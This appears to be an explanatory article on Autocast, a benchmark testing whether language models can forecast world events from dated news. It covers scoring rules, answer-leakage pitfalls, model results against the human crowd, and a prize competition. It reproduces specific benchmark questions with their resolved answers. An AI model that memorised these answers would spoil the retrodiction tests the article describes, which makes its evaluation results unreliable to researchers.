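# Autocast: testing whether neural networks can forecast world events

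## What Autocast is, who built it and why

Autocast is a dataset for testing whether a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can forecast world events as well as people. It pairs several thousand questions from public forecasting contests with an archive of news articles sorted by date. Zou, Xiao and colleagues introduced it in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, which they posted in June 2022 and published that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

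One Autocast question, which opened on 14 January 2022, was whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with an estimated range of at least 10,000 km before 1 January 2023. North Korea had not launched an ICBM since 2017. The question page, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2023, will North Korea launch an ICBM* (2022), specified in advance that range estimates would come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If the think tank gave a span of distances, the highest would be used, and a missile presented as a space rocket would still count. Ninety-three people made 334 forecasts. The answer was yes, and the official closing date was 23 March 2022.

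A model tested on this question must make a forecast for each day from 14 January to 23 March, using only the news available by that day. An article from 18 January reports a test of tactical guided missiles. By 22 February North Korea is boasting of missiles that can hit the United States, and on 14 March it seems to be preparing another ICBM test. A good forecaster should raise its probability as these reports come in. The exercise is a retrodiction, meaning a forecast of a past event that uses only information from before it happened. The test is worthless if the answer reaches the model another way, which researchers call leakage.

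Open Nuclear Network's *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test* puts the launch at about 2:33 pm local time on 24 March, the day after the official closing date. Good Judgment Open didn't close the page until 30 March, and then set the closing date back. News up to the official date stops just before the launch, but a model given news up to 30 March could have copied the answer from a headline.

### How people forecast, and how to score them

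Autocast is entirely about judgmental forecasting, in which a person weighs whatever seems relevant (news, background knowledge, perhaps a statistical model too) and settles on a number. In statistical forecasting, a person instead builds a model of past numbers, such as monthly unemployment, and extends the series. The person tunes the model but doesn't adjust its individual forecasts. Zou and colleagues explain that this works well when there are many past observations and the future resembles them. The missile question calls for judgment because four years with no ICBM launches provide little data for a statistical model.

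Judgment of this sort is scarce, so people apply it to few questions. The researchers want to automate it for that reason and because models can process text quickly. They also think models can practise on past events in a way people can't. A model trained only on text from 1980 or earlier could practise by estimating how likely the Soviet Union was to collapse, whereas a person already knows that it did.

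Autocast's questions come from forecasting tournaments, public contests in which people forecast the answers to set questions and are scored once the answers are known. Each question has a start date and a close date, the last day for forecasts, and participants can revise theirs as often as they like in between. The organisers resolve the question, meaning that they officially settle its answer, after the close date or earlier if events decide it. The missile question could have stayed open until the end of 2022, but the launch in March settled it.

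Early resolution makes scoring open to exploitation, because a question can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the deadline. A participant could forecast nearly 100% at the start, when only a yes can end the question, and lower the forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus, another large forecasting site, averages scores over the question's whole planned life and gives a score of zero for the days after an early resolution, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

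The sites also combine individual forecasts into a crowd forecast, which they update while the question is open. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open, according to Zou and colleagues, takes the median of the most recent 40% of forecasts. Metaculus finds its combined forecast less noisy and less biased than most of the individual forecasters. Autocast's human standard is therefore demanding, and a model that does worse than the crowd may still do as well as a typical participant.

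A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Real scores can be quite close to that. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, scored 743 of its own predictions and got 0.217.

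It doesn't pay to shade a forecast under this rule. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the average score works out to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is luck that nobody can avoid, and the first disappears only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper", and plenty of sensible-looking rules lack it. Metaculus gives the example of paying people the probability they put on whatever actually happened. On the question of whether a fair die will land on six, an honest 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% earns 0.80. (Metaculus itself uses a logarithmic score. That is also proper, but its penalty for a confident miss has no ceiling, whereas the Brier penalty stops at 1.)

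Calibration alone is not worth much. If five of ten questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% on five of the questions, four of which turn out yes, and 20% on the other five, one of which turns out yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call that ability discrimination and discuss ways of separating it from calibration in a Brier score.

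Accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster favored the correct answer, ignores how confident the forecaster was. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as yes, so they are equally accurate, although their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0001 if the event happens, and 0.26 and 0.98 if it doesn't. This limitation applies to Autocast's best-known result, which compares the best model's 65% accuracy on true/false questions with the crowd's 92%. A later project, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), reported Brier scores instead.

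### The authors, and Steinhardt's other forecasting project

Ten people from four universities wrote the Autocast paper. Andy Zou, Tristan Xiao, Ryan Jia, Richard Li, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks were at UC Berkeley, Joe Kwon was at MIT, Mantas Mazeika was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Owain Evans was at Oxford. Steinhardt, Hendrycks, Song and Evans worked on it with students.

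Steinhardt was also running a project, easily confused with Autocast, in which people forecast the progress of AI rather than machines forecasting world events. In August 2021 Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts, with prize money, of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022 and in each of the three years after. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Hendrycks, Song, Steinhardt and others had released that year. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%, because of a result that came out that day.

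Steinhardt (2022) discussed the forecasters' underestimate of progress on MATH in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering. Still, the MATH episode is a reason not to assume that a low first score on a new benchmark, including Autocast, will last. Under the authors' announcement, *Paper: Forecasting world events with neural nets*, a reader asked when AI would reach human level. The reply pointed to a Metaculus question about Autocast's question set, where the median forecast for near-human performance was 2026.

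### ForecastQA and the GPT-3 trial

Autocast had two close predecessors, and its creators criticise both. One was *ForecastQA*, a set of 10,392 questions built by Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020). They paid online workers to read news articles from 2019 and write questions that would have been forecasts before the articles appeared. Other workers checked the questions, and the researchers threw out 31%. To answer a question, models could use only articles from before the month its source article was published. The best model, built on Google's language model BERT, got 60.1% right.

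Zou and colleagues object that the workers had no forecasting experience and often wrote questions that were ambiguous or made no sense, such as "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" They say that a high percentage of the questions have such faults but give no count. Writing questions backwards from the news can also reveal part of the answer. For example, Jin and colleagues print a question about which country will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019, which reveals that some country will. A tournament question can't reveal the outcome in this way because it is written before anyone knows it.

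The human baseline was also weak. Seven computer science graduate students answered 150 of the questions after the events. They were told to ignore what they knew and to skip any question where they couldn't, and they skipped 28.3% on average. On the rest, their majority answer was right 79.4% of the time when they could search Google for earlier articles, and 71.2% when they had only the ten articles given to the models. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody can check how well the students ignored what they knew. Autocast's crowd forecasts, by contrast, were made while the questions were open.

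ForecastQA illustrates the problem with using accuracy as a measure. The most accurate model had a Brier score of 0.589. A simpler model, which received no news articles, was right less often (57.6% of the time) but had the best Brier score, 0.543. Jin and colleagues use a version of the score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2, so a constant fifty-fifty guess on yes/no questions scores 0.5 rather than 0.25.

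The other predecessor was a blog experiment from May 2022, *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions*. Kirk Bonde (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the 788 yes/no questions that Metaculus had clearly resolved, with three sample forecasts in the prompt to show the format. GPT-3's mean squared error, or Brier score, was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the Metaculus crowd. Picking probabilities at random would give the same score as GPT-3, and answering 50% every time would give a better one.

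Zou and colleagues object that nobody filtered the questions by date, so GPT-3's training text would have contained some of the answers. Kirk Bonde said the same in the post. Leaked answers should have raised GPT-3's score, but it still did no better than chance, so leakage can't explain the result. Bonde guessed that GPT-3 had trouble turning beliefs into numbers. The prompt may also have hurt its performance, since it left out the full question descriptions and all three sample forecasts were between 43% and 64%. But if GPT-3 had done well, nobody could have told whether it was forecasting or remembering the answers, and Autocast's dated news archive is meant to solve that problem.

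### The authors' safety case and their doubts about it

The paper's supplement contains a risk sheet, a questionnaire on how a piece of research bears on existential risk from AI. In it, Zou and colleagues argue that automated forecasts could help institutions answer the factual questions that policies depend on, at a time when AI is changing society quickly. They suggest that better forecasts might help political leaders avoid situations that could start a large war, and that a lower risk of conflict would reduce the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. They also hope that good forecasts would counter manipulative AI systems and a general decline in how well societies reason. They argue for these benefits but do not test whether anyone makes better decisions with machine forecasts.

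The authors also write in the same sheet that forecasting suits events with probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%, a range that excludes rare catastrophes. They cite Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock's point that nobody has worked out how to run a tournament on probabilities below 1%. Brier scores barely penalize errors that small. If events have a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0% scores on average only 0.01² = 0.0001 worse per question than one who says 1%, however terrible the events are. A tournament also covers only questions that somebody thought to pose. The authors think finding dangers that everyone has overlooked would reduce risk more than refining an estimate by a few percentage points.

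They also worry about users. Leaders may put off a decision to wait for a more reliable forecast when acting early would have been cheaper. People may read a 3% forecast as a promise that the event won't happen. They also tend to trust automated systems too much, so a forecasting tool could increase their confidence more than their knowledge and lead them to take bigger risks.

The most serious doubt about the safety case is whether better forecasting would simply mean more capable AI. The authors call the relationship between the two unclear and quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that "prediction is the essence of intelligence." Their main counterargument is that IQ predicts people's forecasting skill only moderately, and hardly at all at the extremes, which suggests that forecasting is a specific skill. This is weak evidence, because what holds for people may not hold for language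 models. The authors would rather researchers built better forecasting systems around a model than made the model itself more capable. If even that work turns out to advance general capabilities, they advise safety researchers to stop working on the problem.

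## Collecting the questions and the dated news

Zou and colleagues took every question available on three tournament sites: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, which belonged to a Georgetown University think tank. This gave them 6,707 questions, of which 3,722 had resolved. About 31% concern politics. Social issues (including Covid-19), science and technology, and the economy account for about a fifth each. The sorting is rough, since a question about vacancies on the US Supreme Court is classed under the economy.

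That question is multiple-choice, with options from zero vacancies to "3 or more" (the answer for 2021 was zero). Other questions are true/false, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021 (no). The rest ask for a number or a date, such as Putin's approval rating three months after a possible invasion of Ukraine (83), or when the US–Canada border would reopen (8 November 2021).

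Each record holds the question, its start and close dates, the answer if there is one, and the daily crowd forecasts. It also includes background text with the exact terms of resolution, and links that participants posted. The 2,985 unresolved questions, some of them about events decades away, can't be used for testing. Zou and colleagues suggest training on them with the crowd forecast in place of the answer, but they didn't do this with their own models.

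Some records are faulty. *"weeks below" questions that do not include dates* (nlothian, 2022), a thread on the forum of a later Autocast competition, quotes a question about flu hospitalizations in New York "for the weeks shown below" that showed no weeks. The organisers replied that such questions should appear only in the training data, and that contestants could work out the dates from the crowd forecasts. The example does not quite fit the claim by Zou and colleagues, who had criticised ForecastQA for ambiguous questions, that their own were "always unambiguous given the full question description."

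### Adding negated questions

If most true/false questions resolve no, a model can score well by answering no every time. Zou and colleagues balanced the answers by adding a negated copy of each question, so a model that always gives the same answer gets about 50%. The negated copy of the missile question, for example, would be whether North Korea will *not* launch an ICBM, with the answer and the crowd forecast reversed. GPT-3 wrote the copies and the researchers checked them by hand.

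A model that has learned to recognise negated wording can still use it as a shortcut. If 60% of the original questions resolve no, the model can answer no to the originals and yes to the negated copies, and be right 60% of the time without any information about world events.

The copies also make the test set look bigger than it is, since only 390 of its 775 true/false questions are originals. With 390 independent questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 775. A gap of a point or two between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

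The counts in the supplement by Zou and colleagues imply that the test set has 385 negations, five fewer than originals, and that the training set has five more negations than originals. The negated versions of five test questions probably ended up in the training data, where a model could learn their answers, but five questions are too few to change the results much.

### Splitting by date

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into training and test sets at random, but in forecasting this would leak answers. Zou and colleagues give the example of a test question, "Will Trump win the 2020 election?", and a later training question, "Will President Biden pass the stimulus?" A model trained on the later question can infer the election result from the words "President Biden".

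They therefore split the questions at 11 May 2021. Questions that closed or resolved before that date are for training, and those that closed or resolved afterwards, up to mid-2022, are for testing. These are the resolved questions in each set, with negated copies included:

| Question type | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 3,187 | 775 |
| Multiple-choice | 753 | 176 |
| Numerical | 471 | 341 |
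| Total | 4,411 | 1,292 |

Because the questions are split by date, the test set has a different mix of subjects and answer types from the training set. Social questions rise from 12.6% of the training set to 28.2% of the test set, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the pandemic, and numerical questions rise from 11% to 26%. They regard such shifts as part of forecasting, which seems right, since real forecasters also face subjects that rarely came up before. But a poor test score can therefore reflect unfamiliar subject matter as well as poor judgment.

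The split also doesn't separate the two periods completely. pjmathematician (2022), in *Usage of data before May 2021 for questions of 2019, 2020*, noticed that the test data reached back to 2019 and 2020, and the competition's organisers confirmed that the split used each question's close date. A test question could therefore open in 2019 and close in late 2021. If a model trained on questions up to May 2021 makes a forecast for a day in 2019, it has already learned from later events. Its final forecast for the same question doesn't have this problem.

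### The news archive

A fair retrodiction for a given day requires a model that was trained only on text from before that day and receives only articles published by then. The researchers met the first condition by choosing older models. T5, the Google language model behind most of their systems, was trained on text written before 2020. This condition gets harder to meet every year, because the training text of newer models covers the events in Autocast.

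The archive for the second condition contains more than 200 GB of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. They come from Common Crawl, an organisation that keeps copies of public web pages. A model can search the articles published up to the day of its forecast and receive the best matches along with the question.

A fixed archive is safer than a live search engine, where a page may have changed since its stated date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the same Common Crawl news collection for this reason, and describes the collection's dates as accurate. Autocast's first search step is also fairly safe, because it ranks articles by the words they share with the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends simple word matching because a more sophisticated search model may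 have learned from later events which old articles would matter. But Autocast's models use a neural network to reorder the results, so some of this risk remains.

Any collection that nobody has checked by hand can contain wrong dates. For *LEAF* (2026), a newer forecasting benchmark, experts examined 500 automatically retrieved news dates and found that 43 (8.6%) let in later information. An automated fact-check reduced that number to eight. These figures come from a different retrieval system, so Autocast's error rate could be higher or lower.

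Even correct dates can be too coarse. In *Questions without time-zones*, hrosspet (2022) counted 172 Autocast questions whose close times had no time zone, and the organisers said to assume UTC. The articles' dates have no time zone either. When North Korea launched its missile on the afternoon of 24 March, it was still 10:33 pm on 23 March in California. A report published there before midnight could be dated 23 March, the official closing date, and get past the filter.

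### Late articles that nearly report the answer

Autocast allows articles published up to the day a question closes or resolves. By then the news may contain most of the answer. *AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023), which describes a later system built for this dataset, gives the example of a question about how many hurricanes of Category 4 or above would occur in the Atlantic between 5 July and 30 November 2019. The correct option is two.

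The system's top three articles date from 29, 25 and 29 November. One has the headline "A fierce Atlantic hurricane season is just about over." According to its summary, the season had six hurricanes. Three were major (with winds of at least 111 mph), and two of those, Dorian and Lorenzo, reached Category 5. The National Hurricane Center expected no more storms that season. So the answer has to be two or three, depending on whether the other major hurricane reached Category 4. A correct answer is therefore little evidence that a model can forecast, since it only has to read the report.

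Yan and colleagues present the example as a success. Their system favours late articles because the human crowd's accuracy improves fastest near the end of a question. Plain word matching had returned articles from around the question's start date, which they considered too thin "for a retrospective answer." So the dataset permits this kind of lookup, but how much a model benefits depends on how it searches. This question closed in 2019, so it is in the training set and can't have raised anyone's test score. Training on such questions may still teach a model to look for the answer in the news instead of weighing evidence.

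All of this is within Autocast's rules, and it doesn't make the comparison with people unfair, because human forecasters could read the same articles and the crowd baseline is the last crowd forecast before the question closed. But it limits what the scores mean, since the accuracy of a final forecast on the hurricane question is weak evidence of how well a person or a model would have done in July.

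One remedy is to cut off the news earlier. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes a check that excludes articles dated later than two days before a question closes, and earlier articles that already state the outcome. The date rule would remove both articles from 29 November but keep the one from 25 November, when the season had only five days left. Two days is probably too short a margin for questions that count events over several months.

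### Dates that hint at the answer

The length of the news window can reveal the answer, because a "will X happen by this date" question can resolve early only if the answer is yes. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, gives the example of a question that opened on 17 April 2023 and asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. The rocket lifted off on 20 April. If a researcher tests a model on several dates spread between the question's opening and its resolution, those dates depend on the outcome, and a series that stops on 20 April suggests a launch.

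Halawi and colleagues instead calculate five dates from when a question opened and when it was due to close, and drop any that fall after it resolved. For the Starship question, their formula gives dates about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after it opened. Only the first two come before liftoff. Those two dates give the model no information about the outcome, because they would have been the same if the rocket had not launched.

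They don't apply this general argument to Autocast, but by inference it fits. The missile question has a deadline of 1 January 2023, and its news stops on 23 March 2022. A model that sees this nine-month gap could guess that a launch ended the question early. The hint is plainest when the model receives the dates directly, as in AutoCast++, where Yan and colleagues provide each question's start and end dates and the date of every article. Adding negated questions doesn't remove the hint, because the same gap suggests that the answer to the negated copy is no. The hint isn't perfectly reliable, because tournament organizers may plan from the start to stop taking forecasts well before the deadline.

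Keeping only resolved questions can also reveal answers, even if the model sees no news. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question is in a set of resolved questions in 2025, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10% in another dataset, were there only because events had settled them early. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) raises the same concern about "Will X happen some time before Y?" questions.

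Paleka and colleagues didn't measure this in Autocast, but the missile question seems to be an example. The dataset came out in June 2022, and an answer of "no" could not have been confirmed until January 2023. If North Korea hadn't launched, the question would have been unresolved and therefore left out of the test set. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, a rule that would have excluded this one.

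### IntervalQA: practising with numbers

Numerical forecasts need their own kind of calibration, because a useful one gives a range and a level of confidence. A forecast of global Covid-19 cases, for example, might give 80% confidence that the figure will lie between two numbers. Autocast has 471 numerical training questions, which is few for learning to set ranges when the answers run from single digits to many millions. Zou and colleagues found no earlier work on teaching language models to set such ranges, so they built a second dataset, IntervalQA.

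The questions in IntervalQA ask for fixed quantities rather than forecasts. The researchers took them from existing collections, including trivia, *Jeopardy!*, school arithmetic and the MATH and MMLU tests. The paper gives the total as about 30,000, but the supplement lists 32,200 questions for training, 3,443 for validation and 6,170 for testing, nearly 42,000 in all.

For each question, a model gives a best estimate and ten ranges, with confidence levels from 50% to 95% in steps of five points. If it is calibrated, its 80% ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time. But an overall average can hide errors. For example, if half the answers are small and half are large, 80% ranges that contain every small answer but only 60% of the large ones still contain 80% of all answers.

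To catch this, the researchers sort the questions by their true answers and divide them into equal groups. For each confidence level *c*, they find the share of answers *pᵢ* that fall inside the ranges in group *i*, and then calculate the error across all *b* groups:

error(*c*) = √[((*p₁* − *c*)² + … + (*p_b* − *c*)²) / *b*]

In the example, the shares are 1.0 and 0.6, so the error is 0.2. The final score, called RMS calibration error, is the average over the ten confidence levels.

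This measure also penalises ignorance. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions could always give the range that covers the middle 80% of all answers. Those ranges would be right 80% of the time, as they should be. But with ten groups, they would miss every answer in the lowest and highest groups and contain every answer in the other eight, giving an error of 40 points. A forecaster may therefore score better by knowing more facts, without getting better at judging uncertainty.

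Zou and colleagues trained four sizes of DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft language model, on IntervalQA. Training widened the ranges at confidence levels where too few answers fell inside, and narrowed them where too many did. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), had a calibration error of 19.1, and the largest, with 304 million, had 13.5. The typical width of the ranges fell much more, from about 2,072 to 305, while the typical error of the best estimate fell only from 20.8 to 18.1. Zou and colleagues report that all three measures fall with model size, but calibration error rose slightly between the 44-million-parameter model and the 86-million-parameter one, from 16.6 to 16.9.

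## Training models on Autocast and scoring them against the crowd

Zou and colleagues kept the IntervalQA training on ranges separate from the forecasting tests, in which models gave a single best estimate for each numerical question. They tested four kinds of model on Autocast, each in three sizes, and compared them with the crowd and with random guessing. Two kinds received no news, so they had only the wording of the question and what they had learned in training. The other two could search the news archive.

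### The four kinds of model

UnifiedQA-v2 is a version of T5 trained on many question-answering tasks. Zou and colleagues used it without training it further for forecasting. It had never learned to answer with numbers, so they gave it the score that random guessing would get on the numerical questions.

The next model is T5 itself, fine-tuned (trained further) on Autocast's 4,411 training questions. The model goes through the questions ten times, and after each small batch an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct answers more likely. T5 answers true/false and multiple-choice questions through its original output layer. For numerical questions, the researchers added a layer that produces a number between 0 and 1, which represents a position between the lowest and highest values the question allows.

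FiD Static gives T5 news articles using Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an existing method for answering a question from several documents. For each day that a question is open, the word-matching search picks out ten articles using BM25, a formula that gives rare words more weight. A neural network then reorders them, processing each article together with the question. FiD Static keeps only the ten best articles from the whole period, a severe cut given that the average question is open for 130 days. T5's encoder, the half of the model that handles input, processes each article separately alongside the question, up to a limit of 512 tokens (a few hundred words). The decoder, which writes the answer, then uses all ten results at once.

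FiD Temporal makes a new forecast every day. It takes only the top article from each day and uses the trained FiD Static to turn it into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then feeds these lists in date order to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with each day's list taking the place of a word. The forecast on day 40 can use only the first 40 articles.

FiD Temporal also learns from the crowd, because its training target for each day is the average of that day's crowd forecast and the final outcome. When the crowd forecasts 0.3, the target is (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 if the event later happens and 0.15 if it doesn't. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model can learn from the crowd's revisions how to respond sensibly to new evidence, which it can't learn from the outcome alone.

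This averaging doesn't distort the model's probabilities if the crowd is calibrated. When a calibrated crowd forecasts 0.3, the event happens 30% of the time. The target is 0.65 if it happens and 0.15 if it doesn't, so the average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30. The model still learns to predict 0.3, but its targets are 0.5 apart instead of 1 apart, so luck in the outcomes affects it less.

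### The results

These are the scores for the largest version of each model, which has 4.3 billion parameters for FiD Temporal and 2.8 billion for the others:

| Forecaster | True/false accuracy (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Numerical error (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 | 82.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 | 18.8 |
| UnifiedQA-v2 | 54.9 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 22.8 |
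| T5, fine-tuned | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 32.5 |
| FiD Static | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 | 40.6 |
| FiD Temporal | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 | 40.1 |

The numerical error is the average distance between the estimate and the answer, as a percentage of the allowed range. The combined score adds the two accuracies, subtracts the numerical error and divides by two. For FiD Static this gives (65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9)/2 = 40.6.

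The combined score ranges from −50 for the worst possible forecaster to 100 for a perfect one. Random guessing scores 18.8, so FiD Static's 40.6 is about a third of the way from chance to the crowd's score. The three question types count equally, but the test set has far more true/false questions than multiple-choice ones, so one multiple-choice answer affects the combined score more than four times as much as one true/false answer.

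Zou and colleagues point out that T5 comes close to human performance when fine-tuned on other language tests, such as SQuAD, where it has to find each answer in a short passage. On Autocast, it also has to cope with articles that may be irrelevant and combine the relevant ones.

### What training, news and size added

Averaged over the three model sizes, the combined score is 19.5 for UnifiedQA-v2 and 32.9 for fine-tuned T5. About half of this 13-point difference comes from the numerical questions, on which UnifiedQA-v2 gets the random-guessing score by default, so the difference may overstate the benefit of training on past questions.

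Random guessing is also a poor standard for numerical questions. If the answer is at position *y* in a range from 0 to 1, a random guess misses it by ¼ + (*y* − ½)² on average. Random guessing's reported error of 0.345 implies that (*y* − ½)² averages about 0.095, so a model that always chose the midpoint would have an average error of at most √0.095, or about 31%, without knowing anything about the world. It could do better still by learning where in the range answers usually fall. Some of T5's improvement to about 21% may have come in these ways.

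The same doubt applies to T5's true/false accuracy of 60% or 61%. A model could score that well using the negation shortcut if 60% of the original questions resolved no. Zou and colleagues didn't test whether T5 was using the shortcut, but it had no news from after 2019, so it had little other basis for its answers.

News raised the average combined score from 32.9 for T5 to 37.2 for FiD Static and 37.8 for FiD Temporal. Zou and colleagues describe FiD Temporal's score as a 15% improvement over T5 and a 93% improvement over UnifiedQA-v2. These percentages are hard to interpret because they are measured from a score of zero, while chance is 18.8. The 93% figure also includes the effect of fine-tuning, which UnifiedQA-v2 didn't have.

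The benefit of news depended on the size of the model. At the smallest size, FiD Static beat T5 by only 0.7 points on true/false questions and did worse on numerical ones, with an error of 24.5% against 20.5%. At the largest size, it beat T5 by 5.4 points on true/false questions, 9.0 on multiple-choice and 2.0 on numerical. Small models may be unable to ignore unhelpful articles.

Model size made little difference without news articles. T5's combined scores, from smallest to largest, were 32.4, 33.7 and 32.5. FiD Static's rose from 33.5 to 37.4 and then 40.6, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that larger models learn to make better use of the articles. FiD Temporal's combined score also rose, from 35.8 to 40.1, but its true/false accuracy was highest at the middle size.

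Training on crowd forecasts didn't clearly improve accuracy. FiD Temporal, which was trained on them, averaged 0.6 points higher than FiD Static, but FiD Static had the best single result. Zou and colleagues conclude that the extra training signal neither helped nor harmed. But the comparison doesn't isolate that signal, because FiD Temporal also has more parameters and uses one article a day instead of ten in total. Training FiD Temporal both with and without the crowd forecasts would be a fairer test.

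### Calibration

The two news-reading models differ much more in calibration. Zou and colleagues combined the true/false and multiple-choice questions, sorted the forecasts into groups of 50, and compared the stated probabilities in each group with how often the forecasts came true. The calibration error was 40% for the largest FiD Static model, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd.

An error of 40% is about what FiD Static would have had if it had been certain of every answer, since it was right on roughly 60% of these questions. On the true/false questions alone, a hypothetical model that was always certain and right 65.4% of the time would have a Brier score of about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Its probabilities would not be worth using, even though it beat chance on accuracy.

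Zou and colleagues credit the crowd forecasts for the improvement to 17%. This is plausible, because a model trained only on outcomes has only zeros and ones as targets, while FiD Temporal's targets include many probabilities in between. The other differences between the models may also have contributed. The combined score doesn't take confidence into account, so this improvement doesn't affect it.

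The crowd's measured error of 8% is probably higher than its real error. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 answers a 90% probability, the share that turn out right will still typically differ from 90% by about 4 points through luck.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The gap between the crowd and the best model on true/false questions is 27 points. If each question and its negated copy count as one question, the standard error is about 2.4 points for the model, 1.3 for the crowd, and 2.8 for the gap. The gap is almost ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.

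Chance could explain many of the gaps between models. FiD Static's lead of 5.4 points over T5 on true/false questions is only about one and a half standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent, though the evidence is somewhat stronger if they tend to fail on the same questions. On multiple-choice questions, the standard error for a single model is about 3.6 points, and FiD Temporal's lead over FiD Static is two questions. The stronger evidence that news helps is that FiD Static beat T5 on both of these question types at every model size.

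Retraining the same model can also change its results. Yan and colleagues retrained the smallest FiD Static with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The model's accuracy barely changed, but its numerical error fell from 24.5% to 22.2%. That drop is larger than the improvement the largest models got from news on numerical questions.

The crowd's 92.4% accuracy comes from the last forecast before each question closed, so it doesn't mean that people can predict world events that accurately months ahead. For questions that had been open for at least two months, Zou and colleagues found that both the crowd and a combination of the two largest FiD Temporal models became steadily more accurate as the resolution date approached.

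The models had the late news too, but the timing affects what the gap between them and the crowd measures. Near the close date, a forecaster often needs to find the one report that nearly settles the question and work out what follows from it, which the models of 2022 did badly.

Subject matter made a difference too. The models did worst on science and technology, while the crowd did about equally well in every category.

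### The prize competition

The ML Safety Newsletter announced a competition on Autocast with $625,000 in prizes, including $100,000 for a warm-up round that would end on 10 February 2023. According to the competition page by Autocast (2022), submissions opened on 14 September 2022 and closed on 17 April 2023. Teams competed on the combined score, which did not penalize overconfidence, and only their best submission counted.

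The competition had organisational problems. At the end of December, hrosspet (2022) pointed out in *Competition deadline changed?* that the organisers had moved the end of the warm-up round from February to 16 June on the official website without posting a notice on the forum. Another entrant called the handling of the change disrespectful to people who had already put in work. The June date also conflicts with the April date on the competition page.

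Entrants also worried about the prize money. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, hrosspet (2022) asked in *Source of funding* whether any of it came from FTX or its charitable fund. The organisers replied in January but didn't address FTX. They said they were waiting for Open Philanthropy to decide on funding, and that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, would otherwise pay for what they now called the "125K round". They also said Open Philanthropy might want to turn the contest into a NeurIPS 2023 competition.

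The competition page names no winners, and there seems to be no public record of which methods did best or whether anyone received a prize. Halawi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no machine-learning system in the competition came near human performance. They cite the Autocast paper, but it came out before the competition ended, so it can't be the source. The claim is plausible given the size of the gap, though the final scores would be better evidence.

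### AutoCast++

The best-documented later result on the same test is from AutoCast++, which Yan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They kept the reader from FiD Static and mainly changed the text it receives. BM25 first finds 50 articles. GPT-3 then rates each article's relevance to the question from 0 to 4 several times, and the system averages the ratings and divides by four.

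One example question is whether Apple will release an iMac with its own chip in 2021. GPT-3 gave five ratings of 4 to an article about signs of new iMacs in a software update, so the article's relevance is 1. An article announcing an Apple event, which mentions the iMac only as a possibility, got 3, 2, 3, 3 and 1, for a relevance of 0.6.

The system multiplies each article's relevance by a score that is higher for later articles. It keeps the ten highest-scoring articles and passes GPT-3 summaries of them to the T5-based model. Yan and colleagues also changed the training in two ways. For numerical questions, the model picks from a set of intervals instead of producing a number, and an extra training objective ties its confidence after each article to the crowd's accuracy on that article's date.

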